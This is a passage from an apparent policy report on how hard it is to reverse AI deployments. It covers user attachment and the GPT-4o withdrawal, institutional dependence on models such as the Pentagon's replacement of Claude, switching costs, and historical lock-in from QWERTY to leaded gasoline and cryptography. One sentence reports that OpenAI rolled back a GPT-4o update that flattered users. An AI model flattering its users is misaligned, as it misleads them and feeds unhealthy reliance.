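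Both trials measured how attachment forms over a month, but neither measured how long it lasts after the chatbot is gone. Evidence about loss comes mostly from companion services that changed or closed. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 such events on 19 platforms and analyzed Reddit posts before and after them. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the events. The effects were generally larger when a change cut off more of what had sustained the relationship.

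These figures describe online communities, not individual patients. Do and colleagues also included partial changes only if users had visibly reacted badly, so their average probably overstates the harm from an ordinary product update. But even a change made for safety can hurt users. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in late 2025, after a 14-year-old user's suicide. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls the ban much needed but reports that several users found it "absolute hell".

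Stored conversation history makes it harder to replace a lost AI companion. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies and describes users who export their chats, write down the companion's traits and try to rebuild it on another service. Users can copy the text of a conversation fairly easily, but a different model may respond to it differently.

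A user's history with a chatbot may do less to form an attachment than to make leaving harder. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed the memory, but it had little effect on most outcomes. However, they had only a month to build a shared history, and the trial didn't ask anyone to move that history to a rival chatbot.

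### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the older model, which had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI brought the model back within days, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

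*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from those first days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One creative professional called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Many users also objected to having no choice.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models offered more of the warmth and creative help users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share is small partly because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

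The extra six months and the two weeks' notice did not end the protest. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the final retirement. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 28% the lack of an equivalent, and 11% personalized support or shared history.

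Some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to software developers through its programming interface, but Wu notes that on February 17 the company removed the version that had tracked ChatGPT's. The newest remaining fixed version dated from November 2024, so even users with the technical skill to switch could not get quite the same model.

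Neither Lai nor Wu measured users' mental health, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Their studies are good evidence of the kinds of loss people felt, but they can't show how common or lasting it was. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which the removal of erotic roleplay from Replika, a companion app, provoked more sadness and stronger signs of loss than OpenAI's switch to GPT-5.

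OpenAI also had a safety reason to prefer the new model. According to Wu, the company listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In April 2025, it had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. But by the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, some users were so attached to it that losing it hurt them. Restoring it relieved that distress but also gave people more time to rely on it.

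Advance notice involves a similar trade-off. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive AI conversation reduced their sense of loss. Two weeks' notice is probably kinder than none, but if a model is harming people, it also allows two more weeks of harm. A provider that tests for attachment early, while few users are attached, is less likely to face this choice.

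### Why the baseline has to come first

A baseline is a measurement taken before people start using a system. Without one, an evaluator can compare users with non-users, but the two groups may have differed before the system was introduced. After a wide rollout, there may be few non-users left, and they are likely to be unusual.

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether the small fall in average loneliness came from the chatbot or from something else, such as the season. They first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, when some of it might already have formed. Nearly half the participants had used ChatGPT at least a few times a week before the trial.

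Zhao and colleagues argue that experiments with new users will become harder as fewer non-users remain, and that taking AI away from existing users is an important complement. Taking AI away works well for effects that fade quickly, but it can miss permanent ones. Suppose a law firm's staff score 80 on a test of reviewing contracts unaided, then use an AI assistant for two years and drop to 60. An evaluator then takes the assistant away from half of them for two weeks. If the loss is permanent, both halves score 60 and the trial shows no effect, so the evaluator could detect the loss only by comparing these scores with the earlier 80.

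Before access begins, anyone planning a rollout should therefore measure whatever they fear losing, testing skills without AI help. They should repeat the measurement during use and, for at least some people, after a period without the system. Giving access to a randomly chosen part of the group first would also leave the rest as a comparison group for a while.

Many adults already use general-purpose chatbots, so it is too late to take a clean baseline for them. A third of the British participants in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. Evaluators can still measure what a new model or feature adds, and can take a clean baseline in workplaces that have not yet adopted AI. Ordinary records can sometimes provide the baseline. Budzyń and colleagues could assess the Polish doctors' earlier unaided performance because they had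 adenoma detection results from before the AI was introduced.

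## Products and institutions built on a model

Organizations come to depend on a model through many small decisions, most of which would be easy to undo individually. For example, an insurer might start using a hosted model to sort claims. In the first week, an engineer writes a prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each claim) and could move it to another company's model in an afternoon. Then the model keeps mistaking burst pipes for floods, so the engineer adds a line about burst pipes. A year later, the prompt contains 60 corrections for this model's mistakes, and the insurer's tests mostly check for the same ones.

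Other people have been building on the model too. The finance team has connected it to the payments database, and claims staff have learned which of its answers to double-check. Security reviewers spent four months approving this particular model, and the purchasing department signed a two-year contract to get a discount. A broker's app reads the model's summaries and breaks if their format changes. The insurer could deal with any one of these quickly, but dealing with all of them might take most of a year.

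The insurer could replace the model or remove AI from the process. To replace the model, engineers and reviewers would have to redo the prompts, tests and approvals for another one. Removing AI would require people who can read claims, and the insurer may have stopped hiring them. Switching models may fix a problem such as unfair treatment of some customers, but it won't help if nobody at the company can judge a claim any more.

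### The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's public release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*. The Commerce Department imposed the ban by requiring an export license. It later partly reversed the ban by letting Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, DW reported, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after its withdrawal.

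Little is public about how customers coped. Patience (2026) wrote in *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* that companies running live services on hosted models had until then treated a shutdown as a theoretical risk. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of the people using their AI tools.

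The withdrawal probably did less damage because it came early. A company that moved to Fable 5 on June 10 would still have had the prompts, tests and approvals for the model it used on June 8, and could have gone back to it. A year later, its engineers would have changed the prompts many times and might have deleted the old setup. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of how much losing a model would harm customers who had built on it for years.

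### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

Anthropic announced a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Fortune (2026) reported that it was also the only one until early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Talks failed, and on March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon and its contractors had six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

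For an article carried by Air Force Times, Reuters asked Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors what replacing Anthropic's model would involve. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. Developers expected to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some staff had gone back to querying datasets by hand in Excel instead of using another model.

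Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. He also called the cost of replacement substantial, but the article gives no total. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the technical step of swapping one model for another on a classified network takes a few minutes. Most of the time is spent on everything around the model, including retraining people who have learned to rely on it.

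Many of those people did not want to change. Some staff deliberately delayed because they were still using Claude to build new workflows, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement. Some defense technology companies dropped Claude, but according to McNamee, the military kept using it in the war with Iran while waiting for a replacement, even after the government had declared Claude's maker a security risk.

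On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, about seven months after the designation. According to a Korean summary of the BBC report, the Pentagon had aimed to finish by the end of August but missed that target because so many systems contained Claude (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

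Seven months is well under Saunders's estimate. The Pentagon may have sped up its approvals, which would add a risk if reviewers checked the new models less carefully. It also had advantages most customers lack, such as the power to order its contractors to cooperate and several large AI companies keen to supply a replacement. But many staff thought the order was wasteful, and they might have moved faster if someone had shown them a dangerous fault in Claude.

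Accounts of the replacements differ. Michael, who had good reason to present the change as a success, said Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. An official who uses the military's general AI portal said they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. But the official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

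### Chinese open models in American companies

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report warned that removing these models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

The chairs' foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), supports a narrower claim. The years and billions describe a general pattern, and the main example is network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about this equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairs expect the same pattern in AI, but they say replacing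 altered copies of AI models "can take months of work".

An estimate of months also fits what the companies told investigators. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had made substantial use of 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operations for each. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most other uses almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash did not base this estimate on an actual removal, and a company answering to Congress has some reason to understate how hard switching would be.

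The chairs make a stronger argument that the models are hard to find. A carrier can locate a radio on a cell tower, but a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into another product. Finding every copy of a model could easily take longer than replacing the copies. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only after an outside developer recognized it. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, so their spending records would not have revealed the models either. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face alone.

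Open weights protect these companies from a sudden shutdown like that of Fable 5. Airbnb runs its versions of Qwen on servers in the US, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts (IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)), and it depends on Alibaba mainly for newer versions. The chairs note that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Anysphere may soon test how hard it is to replace a model that a product is built on, since Cursor may drop Chinese models over geopolitical risk (Constantin's *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (2026)).

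### Is switching already cheap?

Some companies change models so easily that these worries look exaggerated. Developers can write a product to send requests to any of several models through a common interface, so changing models may only require editing one setting. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek-V4, which its founder described as ten times cheaper, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Chinese models. Fable cost $50 per million tokens of output (about 750,000 words), while DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost about 87 cents, so companies had a strong incentive to switch.

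These examples show that switching can be easy, but they are not a representative sample. Both companies chose to switch at a time that suited them, and a company that tried and gave up would be less likely to announce it. Lindy had just over two dozen employees and did not need the approvals that a classified network requires.

A common interface also only passes along the request, which a new model may interpret differently. The insurer's 60 corrections could even make the new model perform worse by warning it about mistakes it doesn't make. Someone still has to test the replacement before customers rely on it, because it may have faults the company doesn't know about.

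Using several models offers less protection than it seems to if each does a different job. Airbnb uses 13 models, including Qwen, according to the Lowy Institute, but a company with that many may still have no tested substitute for the one that answers its customers. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, and by the end of August its general AI portal offered ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Having several models makes another abrupt loss of a model easier to manage, provided staff can do the same work on more than one of them.

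Even a tested substitute might be unavailable when everyone needs it. If a government withdraws a popular model, thousands of companies may turn to the same two or three alternatives in the same week, and those providers may not have enough computing power. The June withdrawal was a weak test of this because Fable 5 was so new.

Switching seems quick for self-contained work such as drafting or routine coding, and slow where a model sits inside an approved system with other software attached. DoorDash reported both within one company. An average switching time would therefore be a poor guide for a regulator. A company might replace 24 models in a day and take six months to replace the 25th, which could be the one making the most important decisions.

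### Deploying now, piloting or waiting

A company can reduce some of these problems before it commits. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models the choice at two dates. At the first, a company can deploy AI fully, run a limited pilot, or wait. At the second, it sees how much AI has improved and, if it has not already deployed fully, can deploy or decline. Full deployment at the first date earns money immediately but ties the company to the system available then. A pilot teaches the company how to use AI, though it earns nothing at first.

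The model depends heavily on modularity, which Tewari defines as the share of later improvement in AI that an installed system can absorb without the company paying for installation again. At a modularity of 1, the system gets the full benefit of better models. At 0, it stays as good as it was on the first day. The three choices are worth:

- Deploy: *km − I + δ(k + d)[m + ρ(E[M] − m)]*
- Pilot: *−p + δE[max((k + ℓ)M − I, 0)]*
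- Wait: *δE[max(kM − I, 0)]*

Here *k* is the company's skill with AI, *m* is the quality of AI now and *M* its quality at the second date, which nobody knows in advance. *E* means the expected value. *I* is the cost of full deployment and *p* the cost of a pilot, while *d* and *ℓ* are the skill gained from each. Modularity is *ρ*, and *δ* discounts later money. (The full version also multiplies earnings by the importance of the task, set to 1 here.)

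In Tewari's main example, if one unit is a million dollars, full deployment costs $2 million and a pilot costs $120,000. The company starts with a skill of 0.8 and expects AI quality to rise from 1 to 1.8. It values later money at 95% of face value.

A company that deploys now pays $2 million and earns 0.8 × 1, or $800,000, in the first period. Running the system raises its skill to 1. With a modularity of 0.2, the system captures a fifth of the expected improvement, so its quality becomes 1.16 and the company earns $1.16 million in the second period, worth about $1.1 million today. Overall, the company loses $98,000. With a modularity of 0.8, it earns $1.64 million in the second period and gains $358,000 overall.

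The pilot raises the company's skill to 1.2, so deploying later pays off if AI quality passes about 1.67. A company that only waited, with its skill still at 0.8, would need quality to pass 2.5. The pilot is therefore worth much more than waiting:

| Choice | Value at modularity 0.2 | Value at modularity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −$98,000 | $358,000 |
| Pilot | $117,000 | $117,000 |
| Wait | $14,000 | $14,000 |

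Deploying now is worth more than the pilot once modularity exceeds about 0.48. With no modularity, deployment would lose $250,000, and full modularity would add $760,000 to its value. To match the pilot's $117,000, deployment has to gain $367,000, which is 48% of $760,000.

Faster progress can raise this threshold. If the company expects AI quality to reach 2.4 instead of 1.8, the pilot's value rises to $726,000 and the threshold to about 0.73. Greater uncertainty about progress also favors the pilot and waiting, because a company that hasn't deployed can still choose not to if AI improves less than expected.

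These figures are illustrations, not estimates from real companies, and Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI. The model also omits the drawbacks of modularity. Engineers have to build and maintain it, and it can make a system slower or more complicated, so the case for deploying early is weaker than it appears in the table.

For safety, the biggest omission is harm. If there is a one-in-three chance that a later evaluation forces the company to replace its model, at a cost of $1 million, the expected value of deploying at a modularity of 0.8 falls from $358,000 to about $41,000. A company that had only run a pilot could choose a different model at the second date, so the pilot would now be the better choice. This calculation includes only the company's own costs. If most of the harm falls on customers or the public, deploying could make sense for the company when everyone else would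 be better off if it waited.

Tewari's advice on pilots is also useful for evaluators. A company should use a pilot to answer questions that will still matter after the model changes, such as how to measure answer quality and which cases need human judgment. It learns very little from a pilot that only produces an impressive demonstration with one model. The company should also decide beforehand which results would lead to full deployment and which would end the project.

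### Rehearsing a replacement

The Pentagon learned how long replacing Claude would take only when it had to do it. A regulator could ask a company to measure this time earlier by rehearsing a replacement. The company would send copies of real requests to a substitute model, keep the answers from reaching customers, and record how long it took until the substitute passed the same tests as the original. This would give an estimate of how much of the reversal window the replacement would use. *Real Option AI* proposed similar timing tests for rollbacks.

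For example, a regulator might decide that an insurer must be able to replace a faulty claims model within 30 days. The insurer rehearses the replacement in its first year and finishes in six days. In the second year, after staff have connected more software to the model, the rehearsal takes 11 weeks. Nobody has found a fault, but if someone did, the insurer could no longer replace the model within 30 days. The regulator could then ask the insurer to simplify the system before connecting anything else.

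Companies should time each stage of replacing a model separately to find out which is slowest. The stages are finding every use of the model, rewriting prompts and tests, getting security approval, and retraining staff. If Saunders's estimate is right, approval may be the longest stage for military systems, and reviewing a second model in advance would save more time than better software.

Replacing a model and working without AI require different tests. To test whether it can work without AI, an insurer that uses a model to process claims could have its staff handle one day's claims unaided. If they normally finish 2,000 claims a day with the model but only 300 without it, the insurer would struggle to remove AI from the process, even if it can switch models quickly.

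Regulators could also estimate modularity when a better model comes out. If the new model improves accuracy by 10 points in a system built around it from scratch, but by only 3 points when engineers put it into the existing system, the existing system gets about 30% of the improvement. Tewari suggests tracking many projects through procurement inventories, software repositories and repeated surveys to see whether modularity falls as systems age.

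A company can't do any of this well unless it knows where its models are. The House chairs recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, and the Pentagon ordered contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic. A regulator could also use such lists to see when many companies depend on the same model or plan to use the same substitute, which no company can learn from its own rehearsal.

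Companies would prepare for a rehearsal they knew about, so some should come at short notice. Anthropic's customers had almost no warning in June. Rehearsals also cost money, and a small business that uses a chatbot to draft emails has little reason to hold one. A regulator could limit the requirement to organizations such as hospitals, banks and benefits agencies, where taking six months to replace a faulty model could mean six more months of wrong decisions about patients or payments.

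## How earlier technologies became entrenched

The insurer with the claims model got stuck through its own prompts, contracts and approvals. An organization can also get stuck because of what others have chosen. If most hospitals use one company's model, software suppliers build for that model and new staff arrive already knowing it. The next hospital then has a good reason to pick it too, even if it would otherwise prefer another. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

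### Arthur's model of increasing returns

Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that increasing returns can leave the winning technology to chance. In a simple version of the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time and cannot switch later. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A technology starts out worth 10 points to those who prefer it and 8 to everyone else, and it gains a point each time somebody adopts it. Each adopter chooses the technology worth more to them at the time, or the one they naturally prefer if there is a tie.

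Suppose the first three adopters all prefer A and take it. The fourth prefers B, but B has no users and is worth 10, while A is now worth 8 + 3 = 11. The fourth adopter takes A as well, and so will everyone who comes later. A lead of three is therefore enough to lock in a technology. The same six people can produce very different markets:

| Order of arrival | Choices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three who prefer A, then three who prefer B | A, A, A, A, A, A | A is locked in |
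| Three who prefer B, then three who prefer A | B, B, B, B, B, B | B is locked in |
| Alternating, starting with one who prefers A | A, B, A, B, A, B | Still open |

If adopters of two technologies, A and B, arrive in random order and a lead of three secures the whole market, one technology wins after nine adopters on average. The first few adopters matter most. A's chance of winning starts at one in two, rises to two in three if the first adopter prefers A, and reaches five in six if the second does too. Even when 60% of adopters prefer A, B still wins about 23% of the time, according to the general formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*.

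Reversal also gets more expensive as more people adopt the leading technology. When A is three ahead, a subsidy of just over one point would get the next person who prefers B to choose it. After ten adoptions of A and none of B, the subsidy has to exceed eight points. Arthur warned in an early version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that small subsidies do nothing once a market has locked in, while large ones can tip the whole market the other way.

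Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces a second example from Arthur in which, unlike in the first, one technology is better overall. Everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 4, but A gains 0.1 points per adopter and B gains 0.3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after. By the 91st adopter, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if people had adopted it from the start.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that B's owner could foresee this, sell B below cost to the first adopters and make the money back later. Puffert replies that people often can't foresee which new technology will turn out better, which seems right for anything as untried as a new AI model. The objection is even weaker for safety, because B's owner can recover a discount only from benefits that customers will pay for. If B's advantage is that it doesn't poison people who live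 nearby, customers may not care enough to pay more for it.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) reports that the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters around 1880. Rivals soon offered other layouts, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which teachers first taught on QWERTY machines. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Manufacturers switched to QWERTY because they could change a keyboard cheaply, while typists could not easily relearn one.

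August Dvorak applied for a patent on a rival keyboard layout in 1932 and received it in 1936. A wartime US Navy experiment suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days. But Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse. *Typing Errors* (1996), their magazine version of the argument in Reason, criticizes the Navy experiment for scoring the two groups differently, in a way that favored Dvorak's layout, and notes that Dvorak himself apparently ran the test.

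A more careful test in the 1950s, for the US General Services Administration, favored QWERTY. Ten typists switching to the new layout needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than ten typists who stayed on QWERTY and got extra training.

QWERTY was also less accidental than is usually claimed. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, identified which pairs of letters could jam an 1896 Remington when typed in quick succession because their metal arms were next to each other. In *A Tale of Two Cities*, such a pair would come up about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 27 with Dvorak's layout and once every 14 with an alphabetical one. QWERTY was therefore excellent at preventing jams, a problem that later typewriters no longer had.

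The keyboard is therefore good evidence that a standard can outlive the machine it was designed for, but it does little to show that markets get stuck with something much worse. *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan that also found no case of people staying with an inferior product, although a laboratory market has no trained typists who would need retraining. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of how typing lessons helped QWERTY win.

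Nearly all the effort of switching went into retraining people. In the 1930s, converting a typewriter to a different keyboard layout cost $5, while retraining its typist took about 100 hours. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, it similarly found that swapping the model itself took only minutes.

### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow down its neutrons. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes the design as inferior to some of its rivals and attributes its success largely to the early start it got when the US Navy developed it for submarines. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

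American manufacturers sold some of their first large light-water plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better technology to use this strategy, but a company with a worse one can use it too. Utilities then ordered new plants faster than they could learn from the first ones. They had already ordered 70 gigawatts of new capacity by the time the early commercial plants came online, according to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017).

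In 1966, advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that a melting core in a large light-water plant might break through the containment building. Only a handful of commercial plants were running, but utilities had dozens of bigger ones on order. The commission responded mainly by demanding better emergency cooling and did not reconsider the design.

Another design may not have been better. The Department of Energy found that light-water reactors had outperformed the alternatives in the commission's experimental and demonstration programs, before commercial competition began. Britain stayed with gas cooling and had serious trouble with it. Its Dungeness B station, ordered in 1965, first produced power in 1983, and for its next new type of station Britain bought a light-water reactor. Lock-in could explain that purchase, but so could light water being the better design.

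No country has replaced a large fleet of light-water reactors with another type. Germany did abandon nuclear power, closing its last reactors in 2023, 12 years after the Fukushima accident persuaded its government to speed up the exit.

### Leaded gasoline

Collingridge chose 1908 for the car example because nobody then could have predicted leaded gasoline. In December 1921, General Motors researchers discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stops an engine from knocking. In October 1922, William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned that lead from exhausts could be a serious menace to public health. The surgeon general asked the industry about it. Thomas Midgley, who had led the research, answered that General Motors had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data, and sales began in February 1923.

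In 1924 five workers died after making tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, at a refinery in New Jersey. The manufacturer suspended sales the next year while a government committee investigated. The committee had about seven months, in which its researchers examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and found no clear cases of poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 the committee reported no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that wider, longer use might have different effects and asked for the studies to continue. Sales resumed, the government did not follow up properly, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research.

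The early testing of leaded gasoline closely resembled a modern safety evaluation. Competent investigators found little harm, but they said clearly that a short study could not rule out harm that developed slowly. People remembered the finding, but few acted on the warning. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had predicted in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. By 1936, about 90% of American gasoline contained lead.

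Carmakers designed engines for leaded gasoline, and refiners designed plants to make it. Reversal began in earnest in 1973, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first limits on lead in gasoline. Carmakers' need for unleaded fuel helped, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they were introducing. In 1985 the EPA sharply cut the permitted amount of lead, at an estimated cost to refiners of roughly half a billion dollars a year. The expected benefits were several times larger. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

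Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78% between national surveys in 1976–80 and 1988–91, partly because manufacturers stopped using lead solder in food cans. But adults whose brains had been harmed by lead in childhood did not recover.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Midgley also helped develop these, around 1928, as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in early refrigerators. The first serious warning came in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. By then companies were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main CFCs.

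In 1974, Molina and Rowland predicted from chemistry that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, though nobody had yet measured any damage. Their prediction was enough for the United States to ban most CFC spray cans in 1978, when manufacturers already had cheap alternatives. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and foam, and growth in those uses pushed world CFC production back to about its 1974 level by 1987. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

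The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, at first required wealthy countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But it scheduled regular scientific reviews, and governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop. Chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes, so the ban cost them less than it might have. Wealthy countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and have paid more than $4 billion into a fund to help poorer countries give up ozone-destroying chemicals.

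Wealthy countries stopped producing CFCs nine years after the treaty, whereas the American ban on lead came 23 years after the first EPA limits. The comparison slightly overstates how fast the treaty worked, because the spray-can bans had already begun the phase-out. Ending production didn't undo the damage, because some CFCs stay in the air for about a century. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover only around 2066.

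### Internet cryptography and Mosca's inequality

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA, then the most widely used system. The web had only a few thousand sites, and nobody had built such a computer. Browsers, banks and governments still went on to build on RSA and similar methods, which was reasonable because they had no proven alternative. The US standards agency, NIST, began choosing quantum-resistant replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024.

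Replacing cryptography is slow because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. A browser update can reach hundreds of millions of people in weeks, but a payment terminal or a satellite may run the same software for 15 years. In 2005, researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for checking that data has not changed. The main browsers accepted website certificates based on it until 2017, and NIST has given US agencies until the end of 2030 to drop it completely.

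Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a simple test of whether there is still time. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to migrate to new cryptography, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old kind. Action is already late if

*x + y > z*

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years, needs seven years to migrate to new encryption, and expects its current encryption to last 15. The last record it sends under the old system, in year 7, must stay secret until year 27, but an attacker who saved a copy could read it from year 15. Even if the hospital could migrate overnight, records it sent yesterday would be exposed for about five years. The hospital could not recall those copies, just as Microsoft could not recall WizardLM-2. With a seven-year migration, data that had to stay secret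 for only eight years would just be safe, because the last of it would need protection only until year 15.

The test is awkward to use because nobody knows *z*, and a single discovery can shorten it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods used online, during tests of models they had not yet released. The flaws are mathematical, so an attacker might not have to wait for a quantum computer. They don't affect NIST's new standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent.

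Both companies nevertheless moved their migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and will finish critical systems sooner. In Mosca's terms, they cut *y*, the migration time, to less than seven months. If the hospital learned that its encryption would last six years instead of 15, its seven-year migration would be too slow even for data that doesn't need to stay secret for long. With a seven-month migration, it could protect data that had to stay secret for up to about five years.

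The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that they are restricting access to the research. This keeps the findings from attackers, but it also prevents a hospital from working out its own *z*, so the hospital has to trust official advice. The US government had urged organizations on December 2 to migrate faster. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

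The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the switch to new algorithms is already under way. Defenders had spent thirty years preparing for quantum computers, so they had tested replacement algorithms when the danger came from AI instead.

### Early warnings and late action

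| Technology | First serious warning | Use at the time | What held it in place | Time and cost of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
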